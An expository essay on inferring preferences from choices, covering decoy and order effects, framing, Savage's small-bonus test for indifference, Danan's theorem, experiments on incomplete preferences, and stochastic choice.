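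The two-stage procedure can't explain this, although it also involves dominated options. The target dominates the decoy, so the agent discards the decoy first and faces the same two options as before. The decoy could change her choice from the competitor to the target only if it dominated the competitor, and experimenters design decoys that don't dominate it.

Most of the evidence concerns the share of people who choose each option, and a decoy can change the relative shares of the other options without changing anyone's ranking. Suppose that 50 shoppers in 100 choose the target and 50 choose the competitor. When the decoy is added, 48 choose the target, 40 the competitor and 12 the decoy. The target's share has risen relative to the competitor's, but every shopper could still have a fixed ranking. The 12 may rank the decoy first for reasons of their own, and without the decoy, 10 of them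 may have chosen the competitor and 2 the target.

Now suppose that 60 take the target, 38 the competitor and 2 the decoy. If the shoppers are the same people, at least ten of them must have switched from the competitor to the target. No fixed ranking allows that, because a shopper with a fixed ranking would switch only to the added option. Researchers use the term *regularity* for the rule that adding an option never increases an existing option's share. They also use a version of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which adding an option leaves the ratio between existing shares unchanged. The first set of figures breaks only the ratio rule, while the second breaks both.

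*Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands*, which pools earlier studies and adds new experiments, found violations of the ratio rule throughout, but violations of regularity only when the target was the higher-quality brand. Decoys also took more share from lower-quality competitors than from higher-quality ones. So the evidence that individuals change their ranking of the two original options is narrower than the evidence that decoys affect market shares.

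Later work has cast doubt on how widely the effect holds. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* describes the effect as having seemed large, replicable and useful in the field until papers by Frederick and colleagues (2014), Yang and Lynn (2014), and Trendl and colleagues (2021) appeared. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025) nevertheless calls it robust when people choose by value. For perceptual choices, where people judge something they see, it reports inconsistent findings and some reversals, in which the decoy makes people less likely to choose the target. Its own four experiments concern perceptual choices, so they don't settle the dispute about products. It is safest to conclude that decoys can change what people choose, but may not do so for a given product presented in a given way.

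Even a clear decoy effect doesn't show why people switched. A shopper may find the target easier to justify when it plainly beats another option. She may also treat the decoy as evidence, much as the diner treated the snails. If a poor hotel charges a high price, for instance, she may infer that the target is good value for the area. Telling shoppers that an experimenter made up the decoy would help to separate these explanations, because it would then carry no information about the market. If the effect disappeared, the shoppers had probably been learning from the menu. If it persisted, an observer would have little reason to trust their choice from the longer menu over their choice from the shorter one as a guide to their values.

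## The top file in the pile: choices that follow the order of the options

A decoy changes a shopper's choice by changing the menu, but choices can also change when only the order of the options differs. Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone who receives the files of two candidates, A and B, in an alphabetical pile. She ignores the contents of the files and chooses A because she prefers the top of the pile to the bottom. An observer might wrongly conclude that she prefers A to B.

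Reversing the pile would help. If she takes A again, its place in the pile can't explain both choices, and the observer has some reason to think that she ranks A at least as high as B. Suppose she takes B instead. If he noted only the menu {A, B} and her choice each time, he will see that she took each file once, and she will seem willing to take either. If he also noted the order, he will see that she took the top file both times, and he can predict her choice from the next pile even if he knows nothing about the two candidates in it.

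### Choosing from lists

A *list* is a menu together with the order in which its options appear. Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, study rules for choosing one option from any list. Order could matter because people may examine the first few options more carefully, remember the last few better, or judge the rest against the first. Position can also carry information, as when a search engine puts the most relevant results at the top.

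Their main condition is *partition independence*. If a list is split in two at any point, and the agent chooses from each part and then between the two winners in their original order, she must end up with the option she would have chosen from the whole list. This is equivalent to requiring that removing an option she didn't choose never changes her choice, which is the consistency condition for menus applied to lists.

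Rubinstein and Salant prove that an agent's choices satisfy partition independence exactly when she maximises a ranking, with ties allowed, and within each group of tied options always takes the one listed first or always takes the one listed last. For example, an employer meets this condition by grading every applicant and hiring the one with the highest grade, or whoever applied first if several share it.

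Each such agent's choices fit only one ranking and one set of tie-breaks, which an observer can find by showing her each pair of options in both orders.

| Choice from (a, b) | Choice from (b, a) | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| a | a | a above b |
| b | b | b above a |
| a | b | tied, and she takes the first |
| b | a | tied, and she takes the last |

Partition independence makes these comparisons transitive. Suppose she takes a over b in both orders, and b over c in both orders. If we divide the list (a, b, c) after a, she takes b from the second part and then a from the final pair, so she takes a from the whole list. Removing b can't change that, so she takes a from (a, c). The same argument with the list reversed shows that she takes a from (c, a), so a ranks above c.

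### An employer who stops reading

*Satisficing*, an idea from a 1955 paper by Herbert Simon, means taking the first option that is good enough. Rubinstein and Salant assume that the agent takes the last option if nothing on the list is good enough.

Suppose Ana is hiring from a pile of four files, and would grade the candidates 6 for A, 8 for B, 9 for C and 5 for D if she read them all. She reads from the top and stops at the first candidate with at least 7. From the list (A, B, C, D) she takes B and never opens C's file. Dividing the pile in the middle doesn't change her choice, since she takes B from (A, B), C from (C, D), and then B from (B, C). If we reverse the pile, she takes C. Across the 24 possible orders of the four files, she takes B in the 12 where B comes before C, and C in the other 12. From (A, D), where neither candidate reaches 7, she takes D.

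Satisficing is therefore a special case of the theorem. In the ranking that fits Ana's choices, B and C tie for the top, and she takes whichever comes first. A and D tie for the bottom, and if neither B nor C is available, she takes whichever comes last.

But Ana isn't indifferent between B and C. She would give C the higher grade if she read both files, and they tie only because she stops reading. Raising C's grade to 10 wouldn't change her choice when B comes first. The person who always takes the top file is a more extreme case. In the ranking that fits her choices, all candidates tie and she takes the first, whether she thinks they are equally good, hasn't opened the files, or just likes the top of the pile.

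Some ways of choosing break partition independence. Suppose Ana reads until she meets a file worse than the one before, then takes the best so far. From (B, A, C, D) she takes B, because A is worse. But if we divide the pile in the middle, she takes B from (B, A), C from (C, D), and then C from (B, C). Someone who always takes the middle one of three equally good options also breaks partition independence, because the condition allows ties to go only to the first or the last.

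### When nobody records the order

Sometimes an observer can't see the order of the options. A student choosing a graduate school may consider the schools in an order known only to her. For these cases, Rubinstein and Salant collect every option that the agent would choose from a menu under at least one order. For Ana's full menu, this set is {B, C}.

They prove that if her choices from lists satisfy partition independence, this choice correspondence satisfies the weak axiom of revealed preference, the usual test of whether a ranking with ties fits. Someone who never opens a file can therefore pass the test. Conversely, any choice correspondence that satisfies the axiom could have come from an agent who chooses from lists in this way.

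Rubinstein and Salant argue that economists shouldn't ignore lists, even though the standard theory already fits the choices. The order is often as easy to see as the options, for example on a restaurant menu or in a sales brochure, and an observer who ignores it throws away evidence about how the person chooses.

### What randomising the order achieves

Experimenters usually vary the order of the options between participants, and researchers do the same when they ask language models to choose between outcomes. To see how this helps, suppose 100 employers each choose between A and B, and 40 of them always take the top file. Of the 60 who read both files, 36 prefer A and 24 prefer B.

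| Order | Take A | Take B |
|---|---|---|
| A on top | 76 | 24 |
| B on top | 36 | 64 |
| Each order half the time, on average | 56 | 44 |

With a fixed order, whichever candidate is on top wins easily. With a random order, both candidates benefit equally from the top position, and A wins, as it does among the employers who read the files. But A's overall lead is smaller than its lead among the readers. A is chosen by 60 per cent of the readers but only 56 per cent of all employers, because the 40 employers who don't read the files split evenly between the candidates.

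We learn more by comparing the two orders than by averaging them. A's share falls by 40 percentage points when B moves to the top, so 40 employers must be following the order, provided that nobody always takes the bottom file. But we don't know why they follow it. They may not have read the files, may be indifferent, or may want whichever candidate is on top. We could make the lower file far better than the upper one and see who switches. Employers who haven't opened the files will still take the top one. Among those who switch, a much smaller improvement would help to separate the indifferent from those who care about the position. The statistician Leonard Savage's small-bonus test is based on this idea.

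Rubinstein and Salant prove that if an agent's choices satisfy partition independence, and the options come in a random order that doesn't depend on which ones are available, adding an option never makes her more likely to take an existing one. Decoy experiments test this rule, which is called regularity.

They also describe how an ordinary person might break the rule. They asked 131 students at Tel Aviv University to imagine editing a law journal with space for one more article. Seven papers remained, in an arbitrary order, and the students had time to read only three. They chose the first paper 79 per cent of the time and the fifth only 14 per cent, and almost a fifth picked the first, the middle and the last. If the best candidate for a job is fifth on a fixed list of seven, an employer who samples in this way will probably miss her. Adding two names to the end of the list puts her in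 the middle, which may raise her chance of getting the job. This is an extrapolation, since the students saw only lists of seven.

### Order effects on ballots

California's local elections come close to a large experiment on order. After the deadline for entering a race, the state draws a random order of the alphabet, and all the ballots list the candidates in that order. *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects* (Meredith and Salant, 2012) covers 7,846 elections for city councils and for school and community college boards between 1995 and 2008. If order made no difference, the first candidate on the ballot would have won 50.3 per cent of the time, a high figure because many of these elections have several winners. The first candidate actually won 55.1 per cent of the time, which means that being listed first won candidates about one in ten of the elections they would otherwise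 have lost.

Satisficing is the leading explanation of ballot order effects, and elections with several winners can be used to test it. A satisficing voter with two or three votes reads down the ballot and supports each candidate who is good enough, so they always have a vote left when they reach the second name. The first two candidates should therefore do equally well. But second candidates were about seven percentage points less likely to win than first candidates. Meredith and Salant conclude that, if voters know they can cast several votes, satisficing with a fixed standard can't fully explain the effect.

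Another possibility is that the effect comes from people who turn out for a bigger contest and know little about the local candidates. If so, the advantage of being listed first should be larger when a local election shares the ballot with a statewide general election, but Meredith and Salant found it to be about the same. They also found that winners who had been listed first were more likely to lose the next election, which is consistent with some of them having won because of the order.

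In these elections, a random draw gives every candidate the same chance of being listed first, but one candidate still gets the advantage each time. For state and federal offices, California instead rotates the order between districts, so that different candidates get the advantage within a single election. Meredith and Salant found that the top position helps stronger candidates more, so even rotation doesn't fully equalise the candidates.

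### Order effects in a café and an email

Options don't always benefit from being listed first. In *Nudge to nobesity II* (2011), Dayan and the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel gave each of 240 students one of four versions of a pizzeria menu, which differed only in the order of the dishes within each category. The students chose one dish from each category, and one student won the meal he or she had chosen. In a second experiment, a Tel Aviv café alternated between two menus for 30 days, and waiters recorded 459 orders from one and 492 from the other.

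In both experiments, dishes sold better at either end of a category than in the middle. In the café, items that moved between an end and the middle got about 55 per cent of their orders when they were at the end. With the students, who saw each order and its mirror image, the top and bottom halves of the categories did equally well. A mixture of people who break ties by taking the first option and people who take the last could produce this pattern, but the totals don't show whether it did. Dayan could not explain why menus differ from grocery shelves and public toilets, where earlier studies found that people favour the middle.

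Order can even affect choices people make long after seeing a list. The US National Bureau of Economic Research emails a weekly list of new working papers to more than 23,000 subscribers. In *It's Good to Be First* (2017), Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues studied 2,110 papers from 104 of these emails. The order depended on when staff finished processing each paper and was unrelated to signs of quality, such as having a highly cited author. Yet the first paper in each email received on average about 33 per cent more views and 30 per cent more downloads than expected from its quality and subject. In a similar sample, first-listed papers also received 27 per cent more citations.

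This advantage would mislead anyone who treated citations as evidence of which papers economists find most useful. Specialist knowledge doesn't seem to remove it, because the effect on views and downloads was only slightly smaller among subscribers with university email addresses.

If readers were satisficing, views and downloads should decline gradually down the list. Feenberg and colleagues found some decline, but also a jump for the first paper and a smaller one for the last. They think the best explanation is that busy readers skim, looking mainly at a few prominent positions, but they acknowledge that neither their study nor earlier ones clearly separate the possible explanations. The organisation has since begun randomising the order separately in each email, which spreads the advantage fairly but doesn't make anyone read further down.

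### Frames

Order is one example of a *frame*, a feature of how someone presents a choice that doesn't change the options. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe another from a 1990 experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler. Some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug first and said whether they would sell it back for the same sums. Everyone could leave with the mug or the money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. The difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show whether the choosers' figure is too low or the sellers' too high.

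In a 2008 paper, Salant and Rubinstein represent such a problem as a menu paired with a frame. They assume that the frame doesn't change the agent's underlying preferences but does affect how she gets from them to a choice. An observer with a good enough model of that process can work backwards from her choice to her preferences. For example, if we know that Ana satisfices from the top of the pile, her choice of B from (A, B, C, D) shows that B meets her standard and A doesn't. We learn nothing about C or D, because she hasn't read their files.

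Without the model, we couldn't tell which candidates she had rejected and which she had never considered.

### Bernheim and Rangel's rule

The economists Bernheim and Rangel propose a more cautious method, which doesn't require a model of how the agent chooses. The observer records the menu and the conditions under which the agent chose from it, such as the order of the options. As Thoma (2021) describes the method in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, the observer first discards choices that are clearly mistakes. For example, a vegetarian with a sweet tooth may avoid mince pies because he doesn't know they contain no meat. The observer then counts one option as better than another only if the agent never chooses the second when the first is available.

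In Thoma's example, a cafeteria customer never takes liquorice when other snacks are available, wherever the liquorice is on the counter, so the rule ranks the other snacks above it. If the customer takes chocolate or a banana depending on which is more prominent, the rule doesn't rank either above the other.

If Ana is a satisficer, the rule ranks B and C above A and D, because she never takes A or D when B or C is available. It leaves B and C unranked relative to each other, which is more accurate than calling them tied, since she would grade C higher. If she instead stops as soon as the files get worse, we learn much less from the rule. It ranks only D below the others, because she never takes D when anyone else is available. It doesn't rank B above A, because she takes A from (A, D, B, C), even though she would take B if A and B were the only two files.

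The rule's caution depends on which choices the observer has seen. If every pile the observer sees is in alphabetical order, the file-taker will always take A when B is also available. The rule will then rank A above B, which is the mistake the observer made at the start.

### Is there a true preference underneath?

Many economists treat such effects as errors and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. Thaler and Sunstein, for instance, want to help people choose as they would with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues object that this assumes an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts them.

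They imagine an ordinary man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but never lacks attention, information, reasoning ability or self-control. If Joe's choices result from poor reasoning, SuperReasoner should choose the same food however the cafeteria arranges the display.

Infante and colleagues see no reason why SuperReasoner should ignore which option is at the front. He knows how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but this may not determine which is better overall. If it doesn't, and he feels drawn to whichever is at the front, he breaks no principle of reasoning by taking it. If rationality required him to rank every pair of options, he would have to invent a ranking, perhaps arbitrarily, and it would be hard to call that ranking Joe's true preference.

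They accept, however, that people make a mistake when they pay more for energy than a rival supplier charges for exactly the same product, since we can safely assume that customers would rather pay less. There is no such common measure for comparing cake with fruit, or for comparing most job candidates.

They think Bernheim and Rangel's approach is close to the one they criticise, because it discards choices made with impaired reasoning and ranks options only where the remaining choices don't depend on context. Thoma defends the approach. She agrees it is implausible that everyone has a complete hidden ranking, but argues that the approach doesn't need one. Those who use it can defer to a person's choices where the choices agree, and accept that there may be no answer where they conflict.

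Thoma's defence works for the second step of the rule, but the first still requires the observer to decide which choices to discard. Suppose two employers both take the top file without opening either. One meant to choose the better candidate but was in a hurry. The other had already learned that both candidates were suitable and decided that reading the files wasn't worth the time. We might discard the first employer's choice as a mistake and keep the second's, although both would take the top file however the files were ordered. To tell them apart, we would need to find out what each was trying to do, perhaps by asking them or by seeing whether they read the files when given more time.

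## Savage's small bonus: telling indifference from preference

Some people know their options well and don't mind which they get, but still have to choose. Suppose Ana ranks an apple and a banana equally and takes the apple. Someone who prefers apples would do the same. Repeating the choice may not help, because Ana could take the apple every time out of habit, and her choices would then fit a ranking with the apple on top.

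### What a misreading costs

*Revealed preference and indifferent selection* (Danan, 2006) gives an example of how mistaking indifference for preference can do harm. A planner has to select one of two policies that affect two people. The first person prefers policy A and chooses it. The second is indifferent but happens to choose policy B. The planner should select A, because it is better for one person and no worse for the other. But if he reads both choices as strict preferences, he will think that each person would be worse off under the other's choice. If B is already in force, he will keep it, and the first person will miss an improvement that would have harmed nobody.

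The same mistake can affect a whole market. In *Identifying Choice Correspondences*, Bouacida (2021) imagines an island pizzeria that wants to cut its menu to one pizza. Half the islanders like the vegetarian and four-cheese pizzas equally and the ham pizza less. The other half like the ham and four-cheese pizzas equally and the vegetarian less. The owner should keep the four-cheese pizza because it is everyone's joint favourite. But suppose that 42 of 100 islanders order vegetarian, 18 ham and 40 four-cheese. If the owner keeps the vegetarian pizza because it sells best, half the islanders get their least favourite.

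### Adding a cent

In 1954 Savage suggested detecting indifference by adding a tiny sum of money to the option the person didn't take. If Ana took an apple over a banana but is indifferent between them, adding a cent to the banana should make her switch. If she would give up 20 cents to have the apple instead of the banana, she will still take the apple.

The bonus has to be small because a large one can also outweigh a strict preference. With 25 cents taped to the banana, Ana would take it whether she was indifferent or slightly preferred the apple. If she switches for one cent, the observer can conclude that any preference she had for the apple was worth no more than a cent to her.

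Unlike indifference, a preferential gap can remain after a small bonus is added to one option. Suppose Ana can't rank the fruits, and she would need a bonus of more than 30 cents to prefer the banana, or more than 40 cents to prefer the apple. If one cent is added to either fruit, she can still choose either.

| Ana's attitude | No bonus | A cent on the banana | A cent on the apple |
|---|---|---|---|
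| Prefers the apple by 20 cents | apple | apple | apple |
| Indifferent | either | banana | apple |
| Preferential gap | either | either | either |

Someone with a gap in their preferences can therefore produce several patterns of choice. If Ana takes the apple when the cent is on the banana, and the banana when the cent is on the apple, no ranking fits her choices, provided that she always prefers more money to less. The first choice would put the apple above the plain banana, and the second the banana above the plain apple. But if she has a habit of taking apples, she will take the apple all three times and seem to prefer it. And if she takes whichever fruit has the cent whenever she can't decide, her choices will look just like indifference.

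Philosophers call this reasoning a small-improvement or small-amendment argument. In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out the exact conditions under which it reveals incomplete preferences, meaning preferences with gaps. They conclude that these arguments need not reveal any obstacle to choosing rationally. Someone who ranked the fruits would contradict themselves by refusing the bonus both times, but Ana doesn't rank them.

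Gaps might also help explain why the students who already had a coffee mug valued it more highly than those choosing between a mug and money. Someone who can't rank a mug against any sum between about $3 and $7 could keep the mug if she has it and take the money if she doesn't. But people who dislike giving things up would behave the same way.

### Danan's theorem

Danan turns Savage's suggestion into a theorem about when we can recover a person's tastes from her choices. He distinguishes *behavioural preferences* (what she would select from each pair of options) from *cognitive preferences* (which of the two she likes at least as much as the other). The only link he assumes between them is that she selects an option whenever she likes it strictly better. When she likes two options equally, she may select either. He acknowledges that addicts may not meet this condition.

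His example uses bundles of two goods, such as apples and bananas, which we can divide as finely as we like. Ana always takes the bundle with more fruit, and if the totals are equal, she takes the one with more apples. So she takes one apple and three bananas, written (1, 3), over (3, 0), and (2, 1) over (1, 2).

At least three different tastes would lead to these choices. Ana may care about the total first and the number of apples second. She may care only about the total and use the apples to break ties. Or she may not care about fruit at all and follow the whole rule out of habit.

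Two assumptions let us conclude that Ana cares only about the total amount of fruit. The first is *continuity*, which means that a strict preference survives sufficiently small changes to the options. If Ana strictly preferred (2, 1) to (1, 2), she would still prefer it after we added a small enough slice of banana to the second bundle. But any slice makes her switch, because the second bundle then has more fruit in total, so she must like (2, 1) and (1, 2) equally.

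The other assumption is *nonsatiation*, which means that for every bundle there is another, as similar to it as we like, that she prefers. This rules out the possibility that she doesn't care about fruit.

When the small changes are sums of money, nonsatiation is the assumption that more money is always better. By the theorem, Ana then likes x at least as much as y exactly when she would choose x plus a bonus over y, however small the bonus.

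To prove this, suppose first that she likes x at least as much as y. Then x with any bonus is strictly better than y, so she takes x. For the converse, suppose she takes x with every bonus but likes y strictly better than plain x. By continuity, she would still like y better if we added a small enough bonus to x, so she would take y. This contradicts the assumption that she takes x with every bonus. So she doesn't like y strictly better than x, and if she can rank every pair, she must like x at least as much as y.

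It follows that Ana is indifferent between two options exactly when any bonus, however small, on either one makes her take it. Danan also describes which patterns of choice fit his assumptions. If Ana takes x over y, she must also take x with a bonus over y, and she must still take x with its bonus if we add a small enough bonus to y. The second requirement excludes people whose choices are too erratic. If her choices meet both requirements, exactly one set of tastes fits them and satisfies the assumptions.

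The theorem doesn't require her choices to form a ranking. Circular choices can come from indifference. Suppose instead that Ana takes (2, 0) over (1, 1), (1, 1) over (0, 2), and (0, 2) over (2, 0). She likes all three bundles equally because each contains two fruits. A trader who tried to charge her a cent for each exchange would make nothing, because she would be worse off paying for a bundle she likes no better.

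We can also use the total amount of fruit as a utility function for her tastes, even though no utility function represents her original choices in the usual sense. The function correctly predicts what she takes whenever the totals differ. When the totals are equal, it assigns both bundles the same number and makes no prediction.

### When the assumptions fail

Continuity fails for someone who cares about money first and uses fruit only to break ties. Such a person may prefer apples to bananas, but she will take the banana if it comes with any bonus, however small. An observer who assumed continuity would wrongly conclude that she was indifferent.

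Nonsatiation fails if a person doesn't value an extra cent. If she is indifferent between the fruits, she may then keep taking the apple even when the cent is added to the banana, and the observer will wrongly think she prefers apples. A dollar might make her switch, but it would also sway someone who values the apple 50 cents more than the banana.

If we drop the assumption that Ana can rank every pair of options, habit becomes a problem. Suppose she can't rank the apple and the banana, and habitually takes the apple unless a bonus is large enough to decide her choice. She takes the apple plus any bonus over the banana, but doesn't take the banana plus a small bonus over the apple. From the theorem, we would wrongly conclude that she strictly prefers the apple. If she instead refused the bonus both times, we would at least know that one of the assumptions was false.

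A real bonus also can't be arbitrarily small. Danan notes that experimenters seldom use Savage's method and usually let people randomise or delegate the choice instead. But people who are indifferent have no particular reason to do either. He suggests that even an imperfect bonus would be a useful check. If an experiment seems to show that people's strict preferences are inconsistent, the researchers could add a small bonus to the options people rejected and see whether the pattern persists.

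### Paying people to accept several options

Bouacida adapted Savage's idea so that a single question could reveal every option a person was willing to take. He gave 180 subjects in Paris all 11 menus of two or more that can be made from four paid tasks, which were adding numbers, correcting spelling, remembering letters and copying letters. For each menu, they marked every task they would accept, and a computer picked one of the marked tasks at random. Each subject did this once with no bonus and once with a bonus of up to one cent for marking more tasks. On a menu of two, for example, marking one task earned half a cent and marking both earned a whole cent. (The computer paid fractions of a cent by lottery.)

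Without a bonus, a subject who is indifferent between two tasks may not bother to mark both. A bonus gives her a reason to mark both, but she may also add a task she likes slightly less. The set she marks without a bonus may be too small, and the set she marks with one may be too large. If the two sets agree on every menu, they give her full choice correspondence. If the first is always contained in the second, the correspondence lies between them.

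The two sets matched exactly for 18 per cent of subjects, and for another 40 per cent the first was always contained in the second. The remaining 42 per cent broke this pattern on at least one menu, typically on two, which may reflect mistakes. Among the subjects whose sets matched exactly, 97 per cent satisfied the weak axiom. On average, they were indifferent between the two tasks in 2.12 of the six possible pairs.

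These subjects are probably more consistent than most people, since they had to give identical answers twice to be counted. Among all 180 subjects, only 40 per cent satisfied the weak axiom when the bonus was available. Bouacida thinks this lower figure is more representative. He also suspects that even bonuses of a fraction of a cent were too large and led some subjects to mark tasks they liked less.

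The experiment gives good evidence that indifference is common, but it can't distinguish indifference from gaps in preference. Someone may mark two tasks because she likes them equally, because she can't compare them, or because the difference is too small for her to notice. Bouacida points out that putting the bonus on one task at a time could distinguish these cases better. If a subject marks both tasks when the first carries the bonus, and both again when the second does, ordinary indifference can't explain her answers. This method takes many more questions, though, and someone who didn't notice the bonus could give the same answers.

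### Paying to avoid a choice

Another way to look for gaps in people's preferences is to let them pay to postpone the decision. Someone who can't compare the options might pay a little to avoid committing herself, whereas someone who is indifferent has no reason to pay, because she is content with either option.

Gerasimou (2026), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, combined the two methods. Subjects could select several options from a menu, and in one of the experiment's two versions they could also avoid or delay the choice at a small expected cost. He then looked for the model that best fitted each subject's 50 decisions. Utility maximisation fitted best for 33 per cent of subjects, and models with incomplete preferences fitted best for 22 per cent. No model fitted the other 45 per cent or so well. Many of the subjects with incomplete preferences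 treated indifference and indecision differently, as the models predict.

In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), Costa-Gomes, Cueva, Gerasimou and Tejiščák describe an earlier experiment that also compared forced choices with choices people could defer. They report that most subjects who sometimes deferred departed from utility maximisation mainly by hesitating rather than by choosing inconsistently. A model with transitive but incomplete preferences explained most of these subjects better than ordinary rational choice did. If they had had to choose every time, some of this hesitation might have shown up as inconsistency.

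Paying to delay a choice isn't conclusive evidence of a gap in preferences. Costa-Gomes and colleagues had subjects choose among headphones, and Bouacida notes that those who postponed could then inspect them. A subject might rank the headphones confidently on what she already knows and still pay for a closer look. Paying for a delay that brings no new information would be better evidence.

### Asking people whether they know

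A more direct method is to give people a separate answer for each attitude. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) recruited 639 people online to compare simple gambles. Each gamble paid one amount if a dictionary's word of the day three days later was a verb, and another if it wasn't. Subjects could rank either gamble higher, rank them exactly the same, or say they didn't know how they ranked them.

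To give subjects a reason to answer carefully, Nielsen and Rigotti told them that an algorithm would learn from their rankings and choose between two other gambles on their behalf. The algorithm ignored any question to which a subject answered "I don't know", so subjects had a reason to report a ranking when they had one and not to guess when they didn't. The exact incentives depended on the algorithm, which most subjects didn't read about in detail, but subjects gave similar answers under two very different algorithms.

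When comparing these gambles, 39 per cent of the subjects said at least once that they didn't know. But subjects gave this answer in only about 3 per cent of all comparisons, and those who ever gave it did so in only about 7 per cent of their own.

Several checks suggest that subjects understood the difference between not knowing and ranking the gambles equally. When the two gambles were identical, 93 per cent ranked them the same and fewer than 1 per cent said they didn't know. Subjects also tended to say they didn't know when the gambles were very different, and to rank them equally when they were more alike. Nielsen and Rigotti hid some of the amounts from another 200 people. When both gambles paid $14 if the word wasn't a verb, but each paid a different unknown sum if it was, 36 per cent said they didn't know. When the unknown sum was the same in both, only 3 per cent did.

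Another of their checks is less helpful for telling gaps from indifference. If someone can't rank a gamble against a reference gamble, she shouldn't rank the reference above a gamble that pays more than the first. When subjects who couldn't rank the original gamble did state a preference about a better one, 87 per cent preferred it to the reference. The figure was 89 per cent when they had ranked the original gamble equal to the reference, so the results were similar for gaps and indifference. The small-bonus test requires knowing how often people still couldn't choose after one of the gambles became slightly better.

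Uncertainty about the word of the day doesn't seem to be the main cause of the gaps. When Nielsen and Rigotti gave other subjects the exact probability, 37 per cent still said at least once that they didn't know. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that people are mostly unsure of their own attitudes to risk. If so, telling people more about the odds wouldn't help them choose.

The original subjects also faced the same comparisons with only the two strict answers available, some before the four-answer version and some after. In 14 per cent of the cases where they stated a strict preference in the four-answer version, they chose the other gamble in the two-answer version. Ninety-five per cent of subjects did this at least once. Nielsen and Rigotti treat these reversals as possible signs of gaps in preferences that people don't know they have, but the subjects may also have made mistakes or changed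 their minds. The 39 per cent who admitted to not knowing are firmer evidence that gaps exist.

### Do gaps lead to losses?

Even if people have gaps in their preferences, a careful agent might have reason to remove its own. The AI safety researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell hold that agents with such gaps end up making *dominated* choices, which leave them with something worse, by their own ranking, than they could have had.

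This could happen to Ana, who still can't rank the apple and the banana. She starts with an apple that has ten cents taped to it, and a trader offers her the banana for both. The ten cents isn't enough to make her prefer the apple, so she may accept. He then offers her a plain apple for the banana, and she may accept that too. If she makes both trades, she ends up with an apple again but has lost ten cents. If she had been indifferent between the two fruits, she would have refused the first trade, because the ten cents would have made her prefer the apple.

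Sami Petersen and the philosopher Elliott Thornley reply that a rule using past choices avoids this. Ana can refuse any option she ranks below something she has already turned down. When she took the banana, she gave up an apple with ten cents, so she now refuses the plain apple. She can follow this rule without deciding whether she prefers apples or bananas, but she has to remember what she has turned down.

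The rule protects her against losses like this one, but chance creates a harder problem. Suppose Ana judges jobs by pay and free time, and ranks one job above another only if it is better in one respect and no worse in the other. Her present job scores 5 for each. Tomorrow she will receive one of two equally likely offers. One scores 9 for pay and 4 for free time, and the other 4 for pay and 9 for free time. She can't rank either offer against her present job, so she may plan to decline whichever one comes. Yet if she planned to accept whichever one came, her average score would be 6.5 for both pay and free time.

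If she cares about averages, declining is the worse plan, but she can't learn this by remembering past choices, because she hasn't turned anything down yet. She would have to compare whole plans in advance, and then she would accept both offers, as would someone who adds up the two scores and takes the job with the higher total. So memory is enough to avoid the trader's trap, but an agent that also plans for chance may end up behaving as though some of the gaps in its preferences had closed.

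### What an observer would see

The choices of an agent that follows the rule can be hard to interpret. Suppose Ana accepts any exchange the rule allows, and has just traded an apple and ten cents for a banana. She would now refuse an apple and five cents for the banana, because she ranks that below what she gave up, but she would accept an apple and ten cents. An observer who arrived after the first exchange would see her switch at exactly ten cents, and would conclude that she was indifferent between a banana and an apple with ten cents.

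The observer could discover the mistake by changing which offers she had turned down before. If she had previously turned down an apple with 20 cents, she would switch at 20 cents instead of ten. Someone who was indifferent at ten cents would switch there whatever she had turned down before. The observer therefore needs a record of earlier offers, much as he needs to know the order of the files to understand an employer who takes the top one.

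If Ana instead keeps whichever fruit she has until the bonus is large enough to make her switch, an observer could start her with each fruit in turn. She would give up the banana only for an apple with more than 40 cents, and the apple only for a banana with more than 30 cents. No single ranking explains why she refuses smaller bonuses in both cases. She may have a gap in her preferences, or she may just dislike parting with what she has. To tell which, the observer could take both fruits away and see whether she would pay a little to have someone else choose for her.

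## Flipping a coin: choices that vary when the question is repeated

Suppose Ana chooses between an apple and a banana on 20 days and takes each fruit ten times. She may be indifferent and have no habit that favours either one. She may also want variety, since she eats whatever she picks. Experimenters remove that motive by asking the same question several times and giving people what they chose in only one of the rounds, drawn at random at the end, but many people still change their answers.

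### Asking the same question three times

In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) gave 80 students in Los Angeles ten choices between two lotteries. Each lottery paid tokens worth five cents each, and the number of tokens depended on the roll of a four-sided die. In four "hard" questions, neither lottery was clearly better. For example, one paid 38 tokens on three faces and 77 on the fourth, while the other paid 16 on two faces and 94 on the other two. In three "easy" questions, one lottery was clearly better. In the remaining three, one lottery dominated the other, paying at least as much on every face.

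In the first part of the experiment, each question came up three times, with other questions in between and no warning that it would be repeated. Ninety per cent of the subjects changed their answer to at least one question. Later, Agranov and Ortoleva told the subjects that they would ask some questions three times in a row, and did so with seven of the earlier questions. Even then, 71 per cent changed at least one answer. Nearly all the changes came on the hard questions, with between 33 and 48 per cent of subjects changing their answer to each.

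Each question also came up once with a third option, which was to pay one token to have the computer flip a coin to decide which lottery the subject got. Twenty-nine per cent of subjects paid for the coin flip at least once.

A subject can randomise between two lotteries by changing her answer when the question is repeated, just as she could by flipping a coin. If she picks the first lottery twice and the second once, and one of those three rounds is chosen at random for payment, she has a two-thirds chance of playing the first. In a questionnaire at the end, 79 per cent of those who had changed their answers in the consecutive rounds said they had done so deliberately, usually to hedge or diversify. They were not rewarded for answering the questionnaire accurately, and some may have made up a reason afterwards.

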